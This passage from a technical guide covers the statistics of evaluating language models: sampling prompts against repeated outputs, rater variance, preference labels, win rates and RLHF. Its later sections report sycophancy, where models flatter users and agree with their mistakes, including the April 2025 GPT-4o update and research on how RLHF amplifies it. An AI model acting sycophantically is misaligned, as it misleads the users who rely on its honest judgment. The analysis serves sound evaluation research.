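The ratio W/B depends on how the behaviour is spread over prompts. For example, two models could each be unsafe in 1% of outputs overall. If one is unsafe 1% of the time on every prompt, B is zero, and another output to an old prompt is as useful as an output to a new one. If the other is always unsafe on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest, W is zero, and repeating a prompt adds no information.

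Programming problems seem to be closer to the second case. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 problems five times each under two sets of instructions, and an automatic judge marked the 15,840 outputs. On about 80% of problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five. W was about a third of B for the median model, so even unlimited repeats would have narrowed its *confidence interval* (the range an evaluator reports around an estimate) by only 14%. The most they could have narrowed it for any model was 23%. By the formula above, which Zhou and colleagues also derive, five outputs per problem would be best only if a new problem cost 70 to 90 times as much as an output. However, they mostly used a temperature of 0.3, and W would probably be larger at the settings most people use.

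The ratio of variation between outputs to variation between prompts can differ greatly even between two scores for the same outputs. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways, drew 100 outputs for each model and wording, and used software to score the ideas' originality and count them. For originality, differences among outputs from the same model and wording accounted for 10.56% of the variance, and the wording accounted for 36.43%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 33.70% and 4.22%.

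For any one model, B also includes the variation that arises because some wordings suit that model better than others. With this included, W/B is about 0.2 for originality and 2.2 for the number of ideas. If adding a wording used as much of the budget as eight ratings, the best K would be 1 for originality and 4 for the number of ideas. All ten prompts were versions of one request, so these figures don't measure how much scores vary from one task to another.

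### When to draw several outputs anyway

The argument for sampling one output per prompt applies only when estimating an average over prompts. A claim about a particular prompt needs many outputs to that prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of a prompt's failure rate stabilize after about 20 to 50 outputs. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 outputs and 7 with 50. Samples of this size are enough to distinguish a prompt that fails half the time from one that seldom fails, but not a 2% failure rate from a 5% one.

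Claims about consistency require several outputs per prompt. Suppose an evaluator samples one output for each of 1,000 prompts and finds half the outputs unsafe. The model may be unsafe every time on half the prompts, or half the time on every prompt. The labels would look the same in both cases, but an operator could fix only the first model by blocking certain topics.

Repeats are also the only way to measure W. Two outputs per prompt are enough. Two labels on a prompt with rate p differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so W is half the share of prompts on which they differ. The total B + W is m(1 − m), where m is the average rate. If a pilot draws two outputs for each of 200 prompts, 20% of the outputs are unsafe, and the two labels differ on 12% of the prompts, then W is 0.06 and B is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. If each prompt uses as much of the budget as eight ratings, the best K is √(8 × 0.6),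 or about 2. The same rater should label both outputs for a prompt, because disagreement between raters would inflate W.

Zhou and colleagues consider this measurement the main reason to sample more than one output per problem on their benchmark, and they recommend a pilot with two or three.

### A fixed list of prompts

Sometimes the evaluator cares only about a fixed set of prompts, such as a regulator's list of 300 questions that every model must answer. Choosing prompts then adds no error, so the standard error omits the B/N term and is the square root of W/(NK). In Miller's example, with four outputs for each of 300 prompts, the standard error is 1.2 points for the fixed list, compared with 2.0 for prompts in general.

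A common mistake is to treat all 1,200 labels as independent, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points. That is too small for a claim about prompts in general and too large for a claim about only the prompts on the list. In Zhou and colleagues' data, intervals calculated this way were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. With the correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking were too close to separate. The remedy is to average the labels within each prompt, then calculate the standard error from the N prompt averages.

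Even for a fixed list of prompts, it can help to repeat only some of them. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) estimate the average score over five planned runs on each of 880 coding tasks. If all five runs agree on every task, one run per task gives the exact score, but an evaluator who has seen only one run per task can't know whether they agree. They therefore divide 1,100 outputs between one run of every task and a second run of 220 tasks picked at random, and use the number of disagreements to bound the error in the score. On recorded results from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, the resulting intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 runs picked at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%. The gain depends on repeats mostly agreeing, as they do for code.

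### Why comparisons reward repeats

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues. Wang compared many pairs of models on standard benchmarks and found that variation among outputs usually contributed more error than the choice of questions, so averaging over repeated outputs helped a lot. For example, with one output for each of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by 8 points for the difference to be statistically significant, even when the analyst compares them problem by problem. Averaging over many outputs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

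Both results can be right because they concern different quantities. Zhou and colleagues mostly estimated the score of one model, so B included the large differences in difficulty between problems. Wang estimated the difference between two models on the same problems. A hard problem lowers both models' scores, so most of its effect cancels in the difference, and B shrinks while W doesn't. HumanEval's size also matters, because it has only 164 problems, and a study that has used them all can only add more outputs.

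When W/B is large enough, repeats can be worthwhile even if a new prompt costs little. In one of Wang's examples, which compares two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, the standard error from sampling outputs was about six times the standard error from sampling questions, so W/B was about 36. The best K would then be 6 even if a new prompt cost no more than one rating.

### Raters as a third source of error

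Real raters also disagree. Some are stricter than others across the board, and any two may differ over a particular output. Let S be the variance in strictness from one rater to another, and D the variance from disagreements about particular outputs, including a rater's own inconsistency. If R raters share the work equally and at random, and each output gets L labels, then

variance of the average = B/N + W/(NK) + S/R + D/(NKL).

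Adding prompts or outputs does not reduce S/R. Suppose that differences in strictness alone give the share of outputs marked unsafe a standard deviation of 5 points across raters. If three raters split 1,200 outputs, strictness adds a standard error of 5/√3 = 2.9 points. Combining this with the 1.4 points from the earlier table gives a total standard error of 3.2 points. If 40 raters label 30 outputs each, the total is 1.6 points. The evaluator pays for 1,200 labels either way, but training 40 raters costs more than training three.

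The formula also implies that, when the target is an average and prompts are free, it is better to label an output from a new prompt than to label the same output twice. A label on a new prompt's output reduces the error from prompts, outputs and disagreement, while a second label on the same output reduces only the error from disagreement.

Psychologists have a general method for this kind of planning, called *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. A *G-study* is a pilot that varies every condition that might matter, such as raters, tasks and occasions, and estimates how much variance comes from each. A *D-study* then puts those estimates into a formula like the one above to predict how precise other designs would be.

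*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a worked example with simulated data. Three human raters score 120 requests in which learners of English ask for more time on an assignment. The G-study finds a variance of 0.871 from real differences between the requests, 0.145 from differences in the raters' strictness, and 0.391 from disagreement about particular requests. If the aim is only to rank the requests, strictness doesn't matter, because a strict rater lowers every score alike. The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of the remaining variance that comes from real differences. For one rater it is 0.871/(0.871 + 0.391) = 0.69. Averaging three raters divides the 0.391 by three and raises the coefficient to 0.87.

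When scores are compared with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark, differences in how strict raters are also count as error. The same figures then give a reliability of 0.62 for one rater and 0.83 for three. A claim that 2% of a model's outputs are unsafe depends on this kind of score, so an evaluator who reports only how well raters agree on a ranking can make the claim look more reliable than it is.

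*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied the method to real essay scores. With two writing tasks and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. Adding tasks raised the coefficient for both, for much the same reason that adding prompts helps in judging a model.

### Repeating the grader is not repeating the model

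Repeating a judgement with an automated grader is cheap but may add very little. In Kishore's simulation, one run of one AI grader with one set of instructions has a coefficient of 0.74. Five runs of the same grader raise it only to 0.78, while one run from each of three graders raises it to 0.87. The five runs agree closely, so a researcher who checks only their agreement will overestimate the scores' reliability.

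*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar pattern in real data. Three AI graders judged 141 outputs from four models, given in response to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and graders' disagreements over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between repeated verdicts from the same grader accounted for less than 0.5%. Compared with one grader and one set of instructions, using three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five sets of instructions and eight repeats would raise the cost to 120 times that of the single-grader design and cut the error by only another 5%.

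The repeats in this study were verdicts on the same output, and each model gave only one output per prompt, so the study couldn't measure W and isn't evidence that resampling a model is pointless. Messing's test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, is more relevant because each repeat was a fresh answer from the model. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls on new questions first and then on new wordings.

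Messing also shows what happens when an evaluator ignores S/R. On votes from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, 95% intervals based on one grader with one set of instructions contained the right value only 78% of the time when there were 2,000 comparisons. More data had narrowed the intervals around an estimate that was off by that grader's bias. The same would happen to a company that had the same two people rate more and more outputs.

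### How many raters per item

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) recommend far more labels per item than the formula above suggests. They used sets of texts that many people had already labelled, along with simulated data based on those sets. Their simulations compare a hypothetical model that matches the human labels with a slightly distorted copy, to find how many labels a statistical test needs to tell the two apart. On every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models needed no more than 1,000 labels in total, but the design that needed the fewest labels almost always had more than ten raters per item.

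Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) ran similar simulations with rating scales in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* and found that even 5 to 10 labels per item are too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item when they scored each model by its average distance from the mean human rating. When they instead counted the items on which one model came closer than the other, adding items helped more than adding raters.

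Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain the pattern by what the evaluator wants to know. Adding items is generally better for checking whether a model matches the majority opinion, while adding raters is better for capturing the range of opinion. For example, an evaluator can't learn from a single label that 30% of people find a comment offensive.

None of this conflicts with the advice to use one label per output when estimating an average, as long as the evaluator is clear about which average. Imagine a model whose every output strikes 30% of raters as unsafe. With one label per output, the evaluator will record about 30% of outputs as unsafe, which is correct as the average share of raters who object. But no output is unsafe in the eyes of most raters, and an evaluator who wants that figure needs a majority vote on each output:

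| Raters per output | Outputs that a majority vote marks as unsafe |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 11 | 8% |
| 25 | 2% |
| Everyone | 0% |

The error in the upper rows is a bias, so more outputs would not correct it. Before setting the number of labels per output, an evaluator should decide whether "unsafe" means unsafe to a typical rater or to most raters.

These simulations may still underestimate the total number of labels needed, because they treat every label as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, reran the analysis while tracking who gave each label. For social media comments that raters had labelled in batches of 20, the number of labels needed to separate two models by majority vote rose from 500 to 2,500. One rater per comment was still the best design for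 that measure. For conversations with chatbots, scored by how closely a model matched the spread of human labels, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. They tried no more than 100, so the optimum could be higher.

### Intervals in small samples

Most evaluators report the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. In their simulations, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 labels, and less often with fewer.

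The formula fails most obviously when nearly all the labels agree, as they usually do in safety testing. If one of 20 outputs is unsafe, it gives a range of −4.6% to 14.6%. If none is, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to be safe.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing the usual formula with either of two methods. The first is the *Wilson interval*, which most statistics software includes. For one unsafe output in 20, it runs from 0.9% to 23.6%. The second is to update a beta distribution, starting from Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally likely. For the same data, this gives Beta(2, 20), whose middle 95% runs from 1.2% to 23.8%. Both ranges reach much higher than the usual formula's, which matters when deciding whether to release the model.

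Neither replacement works if the evaluator feeds in every label from a study with several outputs per prompt, because those labels aren't independent. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a model in which each group of related labels has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Whether a sample counts as small also depends on the number of prompts. A study with 40 outputs for each of 30 prompts has 1,200 labels, but for a claim about prompts in general, its sample size is 30.

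## Collecting preference labels from single pairs of outputs

Many evaluators show a rater two outputs for the same prompt and ask only which is better, because people usually find comparing outputs easier than scoring them. The rater's choice, called a *preference label*, depends on two random draws instead of one, and it doesn't record how good either output was.

### How a preference label arises

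To compare models A and B, an evaluator gives both the same prompt and samples one output from each. A rater reads the two outputs side by side and picks one, or declares a tie if the form allows it. The evaluator should shuffle which model's output comes first, because some raters favour whatever they read first. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, describe much the same steps for public leaderboards. They point out that such data contain only relative information, because they record which output a rater judged better but not how good either output was.

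The *win rate* of A against B is the probability that a rater prefers a random output from A to a random output from B. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define it as an average. Let P(y ≻ y′ | x) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers output y to output y′ on prompt x. With q(x) again standing for the share of prompt x, and π for each model's policy:

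win rate = Σ q(x) · π_A(y | x) · π_B(y′ | x) · P(y ≻ y′ | x), summed over all prompts x and all pairs of outputs y and y′.

The prompt, each model's output and the person comparing the outputs all vary by chance. A single label reflects one draw of each, so a vote for model A over model B may only mean that B was unlucky in the prompt, the outputs or the person judging them.

### A ten-point difference in quality

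Suppose every output is either good or bad. Model A gives a good output 90% of the time and model B 80% of the time. The rater always prefers a good output to a bad one and tosses a coin when the two are equal.

| A's output | B's output | Share of pairs | Rater's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Good | 72% | Coin toss |
| Good | Bad | 18% | A |
| Bad | Good | 8% | B |
| Bad | Bad | 2% | Coin toss |

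A wins 18% of pairs outright and half of the 74% that are ties, so it gets the vote in 55% of pairs. B wins 8% outright and gets the vote in 45%. A single vote for A is therefore very weak evidence that A is better, since it is only 1.2 times as likely if A has the ten-point lead as if B does.

How many comparisons would show that A is better? Evaluators usually want 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the difference is real. If d is the distance of the true win rate from 50%, the number of comparisons is roughly

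n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4d²),

where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With d at 0.05, n is about 780. An evaluator who stopped at 200 would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the difference.

Most of those 780 comparisons are needed only to average out the coin tosses. If raters can record a tie, and the evaluator counts each tie as half a win for both models, about 200 comparisons are enough. The evaluator would get the same precision by having raters label the 400 outputs in those comparisons good or bad one at a time, and would also learn that the models are good 90% and 80% of the time. These percentages can't be worked out from the win rate, because a model that is good 10% of the time has the same 55% win rate against one that is never good.

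Some evaluators drop ties. A then wins 18 of every 26 remaining pairs, or 69%. The treatment of ties changes the win rate even though the models are the same, so a published win rate means little unless the publisher also explains how it treated ties.

### How many comparisons people collect

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, checked whether existing comparisons were large enough. The main data came from Chatbot Arena, where visitors type the prompts, and MT-Bench, which uses a fixed list of prompts. Lee dropped ties and kept the 34 pairs of models on Arena with at least 200 decisive votes. For each pair, Lee used the formula above to calculate the number of votes needed for 90% power, 2.63/d².

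Most of these comparisons were easy. The median win rate was 32 points from 50%, a gap that 26 votes would detect. But six of the 34 pairs were within 10 points of 50%. The median gap among those six was 7.2 points, which would take about 500 votes to detect, the most that Lee expects for a typical pair on Arena. On MT-Bench, three of 15 pairs were this close, and the median gap among them would take nearly 1,900 votes to detect. Lee notes that pairs with a clear winner tended to attract more votes, so the 34 pairs probably make Arena's task look easier than it is. A company comparing a model with a slightly updated version will probably face one of the hard cases.

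Lee also asks whether choosing prompts carefully could reduce the number of votes needed. It can help much only if a few kinds of prompt account for most of the difference between two models. The evaluator can then identify those kinds with a small first round of votes and collect the remaining votes on them. When Lee replayed this method on MT-Bench's existing votes, the average chance of detecting a difference rose only from 6.7% to 8.1%.

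Lee's advice to plan the study from the win rate in a pilot of 30 to 100 votes is less convincing. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 votes gives a win rate of 56%, which implies that the study needs 731 votes. But the pilot's standard error is 7 points. If the true win rate were one standard error higher, at 63%, about 160 votes would be enough, and if it were 51%, the study would need more than 26,000. Evaluators would do better to decide what size of difference matters and plan the study to detect it.

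Among the well-sampled Arena pairs, over 99.9% of the combinations of model pair and prompt had exactly one vote, and only one combination in the whole dataset had two. Lee identified prompts by the ID that Arena gives each question, so two visitors who typed the same words may have counted as two prompts. Collecting one vote per combination is a good way to estimate an average win rate. But because the same two models almost never answered the same prompt again, the votes can't show whether a model that wins 55% of them is reliably better on some prompts or slightly better on all of them.

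This problem affects one of Lee's results. Lee splits the variance in votes into between-prompt and within-prompt parts. The between-prompt variance is 0.102 for Arena and 0.066 for MT-Bench, and the within-prompt variance is 0.000 and 0.015 respectively. Arena has one vote per prompt, so each prompt's observed win rate is either 0 or 1 and all the variance appears to be between prompts. The zero therefore doesn't show that Arena's models behave consistently. Lee's conclusion that MT-Bench's curated prompts reduce between-prompt variance by a factor of 1.5 partly depends on this artifact.

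### What a rare disaster does to a win rate

Suppose model A starts to give one disastrous output in every 1,000 and otherwise stays the same. The disastrous outputs always lose to model B's. Even if every output they replaced would have won, A's win rate falls by only 0.1 points, say from 55% to 54.9%. An evaluator who knew the earlier win rate exactly would still need about two million comparisons to detect the drop. If only half of the replaced outputs would have won, the drop is 0.05 points and the evaluator would need about eight million.

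By the end of those two million comparisons, raters would have read about 2,000 disastrous outputs. Each one is recorded as a loss, just as a clumsy sentence might be. A small improvement in the model's other outputs can also hide the disasters. A model that is disastrous once in 1,000 outputs but wins 51% of its other comparisons has a win rate of 50.9%, so it would rank above its rival on a leaderboard.

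Real products have problems this rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose an old version of ChatGPT handled all of these messages well and a new version handled them all badly. If the two versions were compared on ordinary messages, this change would move the win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, which would take about 200 million comparisons to detect. For such cases, OpenAI measures ordinary use and also tests its models on difficult conversations that it selects because they are likely to go wrong.

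Collecting more preference labels is a very inefficient way to look for disastrous outputs. It is far cheaper to ask raters a second question about each output, such as whether it could seriously hurt someone, and count those answers separately from the preferences.

### From labels to a trained policy

Developers also use preference labels to change a policy. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they first train a *reward model* on the labels, which takes a prompt and one output and scores the output. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher.

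OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is the best-known early example. About 40 contractors provided labels and demonstrations, and the reward model's data covered 33,000 prompts. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had the contractors rank between four and nine outputs to each prompt instead of choosing between two. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs, and one of nine contains 36. At first, OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model *overfitted*, meaning it learned the peculiarities of its training data, because each output appeared in several pairs and the pairs were far from independent. Training on all the pairs from one prompt together fixed the overfitting.

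The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Two raters would agree this often if each picked the better output in 84% of pairs and their mistakes were independent. At that accuracy, the 55% win rate in the earlier example would shrink to 53.4%, and an evaluator would need about 1,700 comparisons instead of 780.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, which many leaderboards also use:

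P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r′)),

where r and r′ are the scores of the two outputs. If people prefer one output to another 60% of the time, their scores differ by 0.41. If they prefer it 99.9% of the time, the scores differ by 6.9. A gap in scores therefore reflects how reliably people choose one output over the other, which need not match how much harm the worse one would do.

During training, the language model generates an output for a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the software makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. The goal is to maximize the average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that one prompt with one output is a complete episode. An output's score doesn't depend on what else the model would have written. If every biography of an invented historical figure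 is about a woman called Elara, each gets the score it would get if it were the only one. The penalty discourages the policy from losing its original variety, but the labels don't. A contractor who ranked nine biographies could see the repetition but couldn't record it, because a ranking only orders outputs relative to each other. Recording it would require a preference between whole sets of outputs.

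The average score is nearly as insensitive to rare disasters as the win rate. A disaster that scores 6.9 points below an ordinary output and happens once in 1,000 draws lowers the average by 0.007. Improving the policy's other outputs just enough that people prefer them to the old ones 50.2% of the time would offset that loss.

Training can still remove a disastrous kind of output that hardly affects the average score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard formula for what ideal training would produce. It multiplies the probability of each output by e^(βr), where r is the output's reward and β is the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β at 1, an output that loses 999 comparisons in 1,000 becomes about 1,000 times rarer relative to the outputs that beat it. This works only if the reward model has learned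 to recognise that kind of disaster, and it may have been trained on very few examples if the disaster turns up once in 1,000 outputs or only on unusual prompts. If the reward model hasn't learned to recognise it, developers who watch only the average score will have little warning.

Munos and colleagues proposed a method without scores, in which a model reads two outputs and predicts which one people will prefer. They then search for a policy with a win rate of at least 50% against every other policy. They give an example with three outputs and three kinds of people, in which the second output beats the first, the first beats the third, and the third beats the second, each with about two thirds of the vote. No set of scores can represent this cycle. If one kind of person is slightly less common than the others, a policy trained on scores will give the same output every time, while theirs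 gives each output about a third of the time. This preserves some variety, but the win rate is still an average over single pairs, so here too a disaster once in 1,000 outputs lowers a policy's win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a risk-sensitive version of this approach.

### When raters prefer the fault

When a disastrous output appears in a comparison, people prefer the other output. Labels are more misleading when people like the fault. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them whether or not they are right, and Shapira and colleagues show how training can turn a mild preference for it into a habit. Suppose that 20% of a model's outputs go along with a user's mistake, and that people prefer an agreeing output to a correcting one in 60% of comparisons. By the formula above, training raises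 the share of agreeing outputs to 27% at strength 1 and to 65% at strength 5.

To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and sampled 128 outputs for each. They told the model to agree with the user in half and to correct the user in the other half. Public reward models gave the agreeing outputs a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several outputs for each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more outputs made the kept outputs more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

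Shapira and colleagues assume an unlimited number of labels in their mathematical analysis, so the effect can't be due to a small sample. If raters favour agreement, collecting more labels will only make the reward model better at predicting that preference. The researchers also suspect, but have not tested, that the problem is worse when the rater wrote the prompt, because people who hold a mistaken belief may prefer outputs that agree with it.

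Experiments with users suggest that people like agreement up to a point. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic outputs about 9% higher in quality than others, and trusted the sycophantic model more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that people respected an AI designed to be objective less than any of the three alternatives, including an extremely sycophantic one, but were most satisfied with the ordinary version. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as outputs went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when outputs became openly sycophantic. A rater who sees one mildly flattering output may well give it a high mark, and can't know that the next user, with a worse idea, will get the same praise.

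### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to hundreds of millions of people. User ratings had counted in the update's favour in both training and testing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Unlike a preference label, a thumbs-up applies to one output rather than a pair, but it also records whether somebody liked a single sample.

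The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests. The company then ran an *A/B test*, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. The measures included thumbs ratings, choices between two outputs shown side by side, and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI tested a handful of candidates this way. According to four employees, users preferred the outputs of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

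Several of OpenAI's experienced testers, who spent a long time talking to each new model before release, said that this one "felt" slightly off. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than these impressions.

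The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic.

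According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thinks the thumbs data probably made this worse, because users can favour agreeable outputs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries emphasise this more, reporting that the teams that investigated found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but had no test for it among those a model had to pass before release. It never suggested that the A/B test had too few users, and a larger test would presumably have shown more precisely that people liked the update.

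The A/B test was also a poor check on training that had used thumbs ratings, because it measured success partly by the same kind of rating. Researchers had known about this problem for years. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels trained it, because the model may have learned to exploit their quirks.

Some evidence from the case suggests that people who rate single outputs will miss a model's habits, though it doesn't prove it. The testers who noticed the problem had read many outputs from the same model, while a user pressing a button was judging one. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the post that announced the rollback, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

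But the A/B test also measured whether users came back. People who returned day after day had read many outputs from HH, and their return visits counted in its favour. They may have noticed the flattery and enjoyed it. Showing them several outputs at once might not have changed their minds, and OpenAI didn't report trying it.

Single outputs can reveal sycophancy. The reply about the cereal cafe was recognizably sycophantic to anyone who knew what to look for. OpenAI later measured the problem by scoring individual outputs. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy on a fixed set of conversations, and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. In a random sample of outputs to real users, sycophancy was 69% less common with the new model for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

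The labels that failed in April also came from single outputs, but they recorded whether users were pleased. An evaluator can still catch this habit with one output per prompt if the prompts include plenty of mistaken beliefs and bad ideas and the raters judge whether the model went along with them.

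## Showing raters several outputs at once

A rater can judge properties of a set of outputs, such as variety, only by reading several outputs for the same prompt. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives two sets of five replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The replies in one set range from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?" In the other, all five say in different words that nothing much happened, though each is a good reply by itself.

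Evaluators can present repeated outputs in four main ways.

| What the rater sees | Typical question | Outputs to read per verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One output at a time, with k drawn for each prompt | Is this output unsafe? | 1 |
| A list of k outputs to one prompt | How varied are these, from 1 to 5? | k |
| Two lists of k outputs, side by side | Which set is more varied? | 2k |
| A diagram of k outputs, with the full texts behind it | Which phrases keep coming back? | Fewer than k, if the diagram works |

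### Why single outputs hide sameness

*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) explains why people who judge one output at a time can't measure variety. Suppose people answer a prompt with any of 100 sentences, all equally often. One model does the same, while a second model always gives the same one of those sentences. A judge reads a single sentence and guesses whether a person or a model wrote it. Both models only produce sentences that a person might have written, so the judge can do no better than chance with either. To detect the second model's lack of variety, the judge would need to know what else it writes.

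Hashimoto and his co-authors considered showing judges several outputs at once, but rejected this as expensive. Instead, they measured how typical people found each sentence, averaged over 20 raters, and how probable the sentence was under the model. A simple classifier then used both numbers to predict whether a person or the model had written the sentence. Their score, *HUSE*, is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 1 when the classifier does no better than chance and 0 when it is always right.

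They tried this on a model that wrote news headlines. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 raised the score from 0.58 to 0.92 when the classifier used only the human ratings, but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.26 when the classifier also used the model's probabilities. Anyone relying on the ratings alone would have concluded that the lower temperature made the model write much more like a person, when it had mostly made the headlines more alike.

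HUSE needs the model's probability for every output, which outside evaluators often can't get, and Hashimoto and colleagues tested it only on single sentences. So most evaluators who care about variety will have to show raters several outputs at once.

### Counting, listing and comparing

The simplest method is to ask raters the single-output question about each of the k outputs. With ten outputs and a per-prompt rate of 20%, the share that raters mark as unsafe has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

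Evaluators can also measure variety this way, provided they decide beforehand which features to count. For *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), annotators labelled 100 samples for genre, style and tone, among other things. They agreed 91.6% of the time overall, but substantially less often on the diversity labels than on the quality labels. Counting also misses habits that evaluators didn't think to include, such as ending every story at sunrise.

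Raters who read the outputs as a list can spot unexpected habits. Tevet and Berant asked crowdworkers to rate the variety of a set of outputs from 1 to 5. In earlier pilots, graduate students gave badly written sets low marks for variety even when the outputs were very different. Tevet and Berant therefore had each crowdworker rate the quality of one output first, then told them to ignore quality when rating variety. Crowdworkers also had to write their own reply to the prompt, to make sure they had read it. People struggled to judge sets of more than ten outputs.

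Asking raters about the whole set worked better than asking how similar each pair of outputs was and averaging the answers. It also requires far fewer judgments, since a set of ten contains 45 pairs. Asking separately about variety in wording and variety in content was not effective. Even so, people were far better than the software of the time at recognising a set that said the same thing in different words. One common software measure was the share of word sequences in the set that were unique, and five rewordings of "not much" score well on that measure.

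In a side-by-side comparison, the rater only has to say which set of outputs is more varied. Five people did this for *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If they chose the first and second sets about equally often, any two of them agreed on roughly 73% of comparisons, which is about as often as OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors agreed on single outputs. If they also made mistakes independently, each person was right about 84% of the time, and a majority vote among five such raters would be right about 97% of the time. The real figure for the majority vote is probably lower because some comparisons are hard for everyone.

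*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) showed people four outputs from each of two models and asked them to rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, which model's outputs were more diverse. This scale lets raters record that two sets are nearly equal. Tevet and Berant compared ranking two sets with scoring one set at a time and found neither method clearly better.

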